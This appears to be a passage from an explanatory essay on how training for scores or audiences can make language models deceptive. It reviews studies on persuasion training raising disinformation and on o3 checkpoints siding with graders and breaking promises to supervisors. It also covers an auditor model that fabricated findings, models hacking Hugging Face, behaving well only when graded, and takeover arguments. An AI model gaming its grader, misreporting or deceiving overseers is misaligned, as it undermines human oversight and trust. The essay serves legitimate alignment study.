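OpenAI accidentally made its model flattering while trying to make it helpful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers deliberately train models to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

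For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personal histories, who each read both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the two versions. Neither method directly rewarded deception, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

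A different model, GPT-4o, then checked for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for the second method and lists each gain beside the harm from the same training run. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against the version from before training.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Type of falsehood | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
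| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

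The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is the change for Qwen on social media. Across the 1,024 news stories in the test, the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. That is a real deterioration, but most posts were still accurate. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

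Training for popularity tended to make these models less honest, but the link between winning and deceiving is looser than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of GPT-4o-mini. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and they never received the product to compare it with the description.

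The simulated audience had even less chance to punish a lie. Real customers return goods, leave bad reviews and stop trusting a seller. The simulated audience had no memory of earlier pitches and, unlike the viewers in Immorlica and colleagues' game, had to choose one of the two versions even if both were bad. The experiment therefore probably overstates the reward for lying in markets where buyers find out the truth. It seems closer to the situation of political posts that people read once and never check.

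### Scoring well and aiming at the score

In all these experiments, training could have produced bad results without any model representing the score or trying to raise it. Some newer models also reason about how they will be graded. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse, although a model can do either without the other. Reward hacking means getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what would score highly and acting on that.

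| | Does what the designers intended | Does something unintended that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reason about the score | Solves a programming task in the ordinary way | A boat in a racing game that spins in circles, collecting points |
| Reasons about the score | Solves the task because a grader would probably catch cheating | Cheats on the task because a grader probably wouldn't notice |

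Both kinds of case occur in media. A clip that spreads because people misread its thumbnail is like the boat, since it gets clicks without aiming for them. A writer who studies the ranking formula is like a reward-seeker, even when the formula happens to reward an excellent article.

The bottom-left case is the hardest to detect because, while the grader is competent, the model behaves just like one that does what its developers want. It behaves differently only when nobody is checking or when the grader has a weakness that the model can find.

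### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by giving copies of a model different information about what the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changed. "Belief" here just means information the model has absorbed and can act on.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that mentioned the grader's preference, such as a liking for double quotation marks, as a fact. Stating the preference in the model's instructions wouldn't work well, because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and choose whatever makes it look good.

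Every set of documents described two parties with opposite preferences. In one version, the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and in the other, the preferences were swapped. Without this contrast, a model that followed the grader might have done so only because it assumed users wanted the same thing. The difference in behaviour between the two versions shows which party the model follows.

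To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to incomplete training, partly because the original model had already leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents.

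In another test, with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In each version, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Late in training, the model mostly did what it had learned the grader rewarded, and the gap in promise-breaking between the two versions had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. When the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late model broke its promise 87% of the time. That is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so these documents didn't make it much more dishonest. Learning that the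 grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents said its developers wanted the task done. A similar test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also found that models trained to cheat on coding tests became more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another, Kimi K2.5.

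These results come from intermediate versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released, and mostly from coding, where training often involves automatic tests. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the evidence for an increase was mixed. In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate the finding with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One person's course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

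### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training on many kinds of task may encourage reward-seeking, even as it discourages narrower tricks, which usually work on one kind of task and fail on others. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all use one kind of task, training can reinforce a trick specific to that task up to 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 kinds, it can reinforce each specific trick at most 100 times. But a habit of working out what the grader checks could still earn a reward on all 10,000 attempts.

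*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion more formally, using a toy mathematical model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate in the end if training is more varied. When initial frequency and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in initial frequency therefore requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

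Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on real models. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. If so, developers face a trade-off, because varied training also makes models useful and discourages narrower tricks. Apollo Research hopes that measuring these pressures will let developers address the causes of bad traits instead of training away each one separately.

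### How closely training resembles a market

The clearest similarity is that reward models and audience figures can both be incomplete measures. A reward model can fail to measure whether an answer is true, much as an audience figure can fail to measure whether a drama is accurate. Neth cites the curves found by Gao and colleagues as a more realistic case of the pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted features.

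*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that runs many copies of a model, keeps those whose actions earn a reward and drops the rest. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to whichever copy completed the last one. Suppose one copy in 100 reasons about the grader, and such copies earn a reward 90% of the time while the others earn one 60% of the time. The ratio of these copies to the others then grows by half each round, and they become the majority after 12 rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as a feed can fill with clips that attract clicks for the wrong reasons.

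A model can go through twelve rounds of training in much less time than a television show takes to run twelve seasons. Song introductions shrank over decades, and Facebook took two or three years to make its main repairs. But developers can also undo changes quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its update three days after finishing the release, and ChatGPT went back to how it had been, whereas publishers still remember what used to work after Facebook changes its formula.

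A developer can also change the measure and start again from an earlier version of the model, whereas a chart compiler cannot make musicians forget the old rules. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded it for finding worrying behaviour, it learned to fabricate alarming findings. They replaced the score with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and they added models with no hidden behaviour. The auditor then improved without raising many false alarms.

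Training is riskier than most media markets because it has no paying customers who can leave. A newspaper that relies on a badly misleading count eventually loses readers. *Alignment by Socialization* gives the example of a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the model completed the task. A model that completes it by deleting somebody's files gets the same score. Customers can object after release, but only to failures they notice, and the GPT-4o trial suggests that they may like some failures.

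A model that recognises its grader has some precedent in media, since Gawker's writers could see the Big Board and Michael Smith knew what Spotify's fraud detection looked for. But Gawker's bonuses rewarded writers without altering their minds, whereas training changes the model itself, so it can create the tendency to aim at the score as well as reward it. Gao and colleagues expected that this kind of failure might invalidate their curves, and said that their models were too weak to show it. A reward-seeking model could also do well on fresh human ratings, the check that works against most other forms of gaming, because it behaves well whenever it predicts it will be graded.

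### Can better feedback contain the problem?

Some researchers think this could end in catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

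According to this argument, reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, and aiming at the score works on nearly every task, so more training makes it more common. Aiming at the score looks like good behaviour as long as the graders are competent, so ordinary tests don't remove it. Developers then give the models harder and longer work, which people are less able to check. In the extreme case, a model that aims at its score could try to take control of whatever produces the score.

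The o3 experiments support the second step, at least for coding, but the Olmo result counts against treating it as a general rule. For the later steps, Meinke points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training could hardly have rewarded that act, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. His explanation is an inference, but the incident does show that a model can do harm its training never specifically rewarded. The step from such incidents to a takeover has the least evidence, and none of the experiments described here supports a particular number of years.

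People can take the danger seriously without thinking that current models are bad. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most models at the time were well aligned, meaning that they largely shared human aims, but he was still very worried about future ones.

Other researchers have found that better training can prevent much bad behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They ran more than 50 alignment tests, and results improved on over 80% of them. This suggests that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread beyond the tasks used to train it.

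Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while mostly preserving the models' abilities. They also worked on tests that the systems hadn't used during development and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If automated researchers can fix problems quickly, developers may be able to keep up with new ones as they appear.

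This is good evidence about problems that people have already noticed and can measure. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because a model that aims at the score should do well on an honesty test if it predicts that honest answers will be rewarded. The main disagreement is therefore about whether tests can distinguish honest models from those that are honest only when graded.

A developer could apply the method used by Højmark and colleagues at several stages of training to get some indication of whether the model was becoming more sensitive to what the grader wants, even if its ordinary test scores were perfect. But if the developer then trained against this measure, it would become a target too. When the researchers explicitly stated the conflict between grader and users, some models, including GPT-5.5, treated it as a test and sided with the users.
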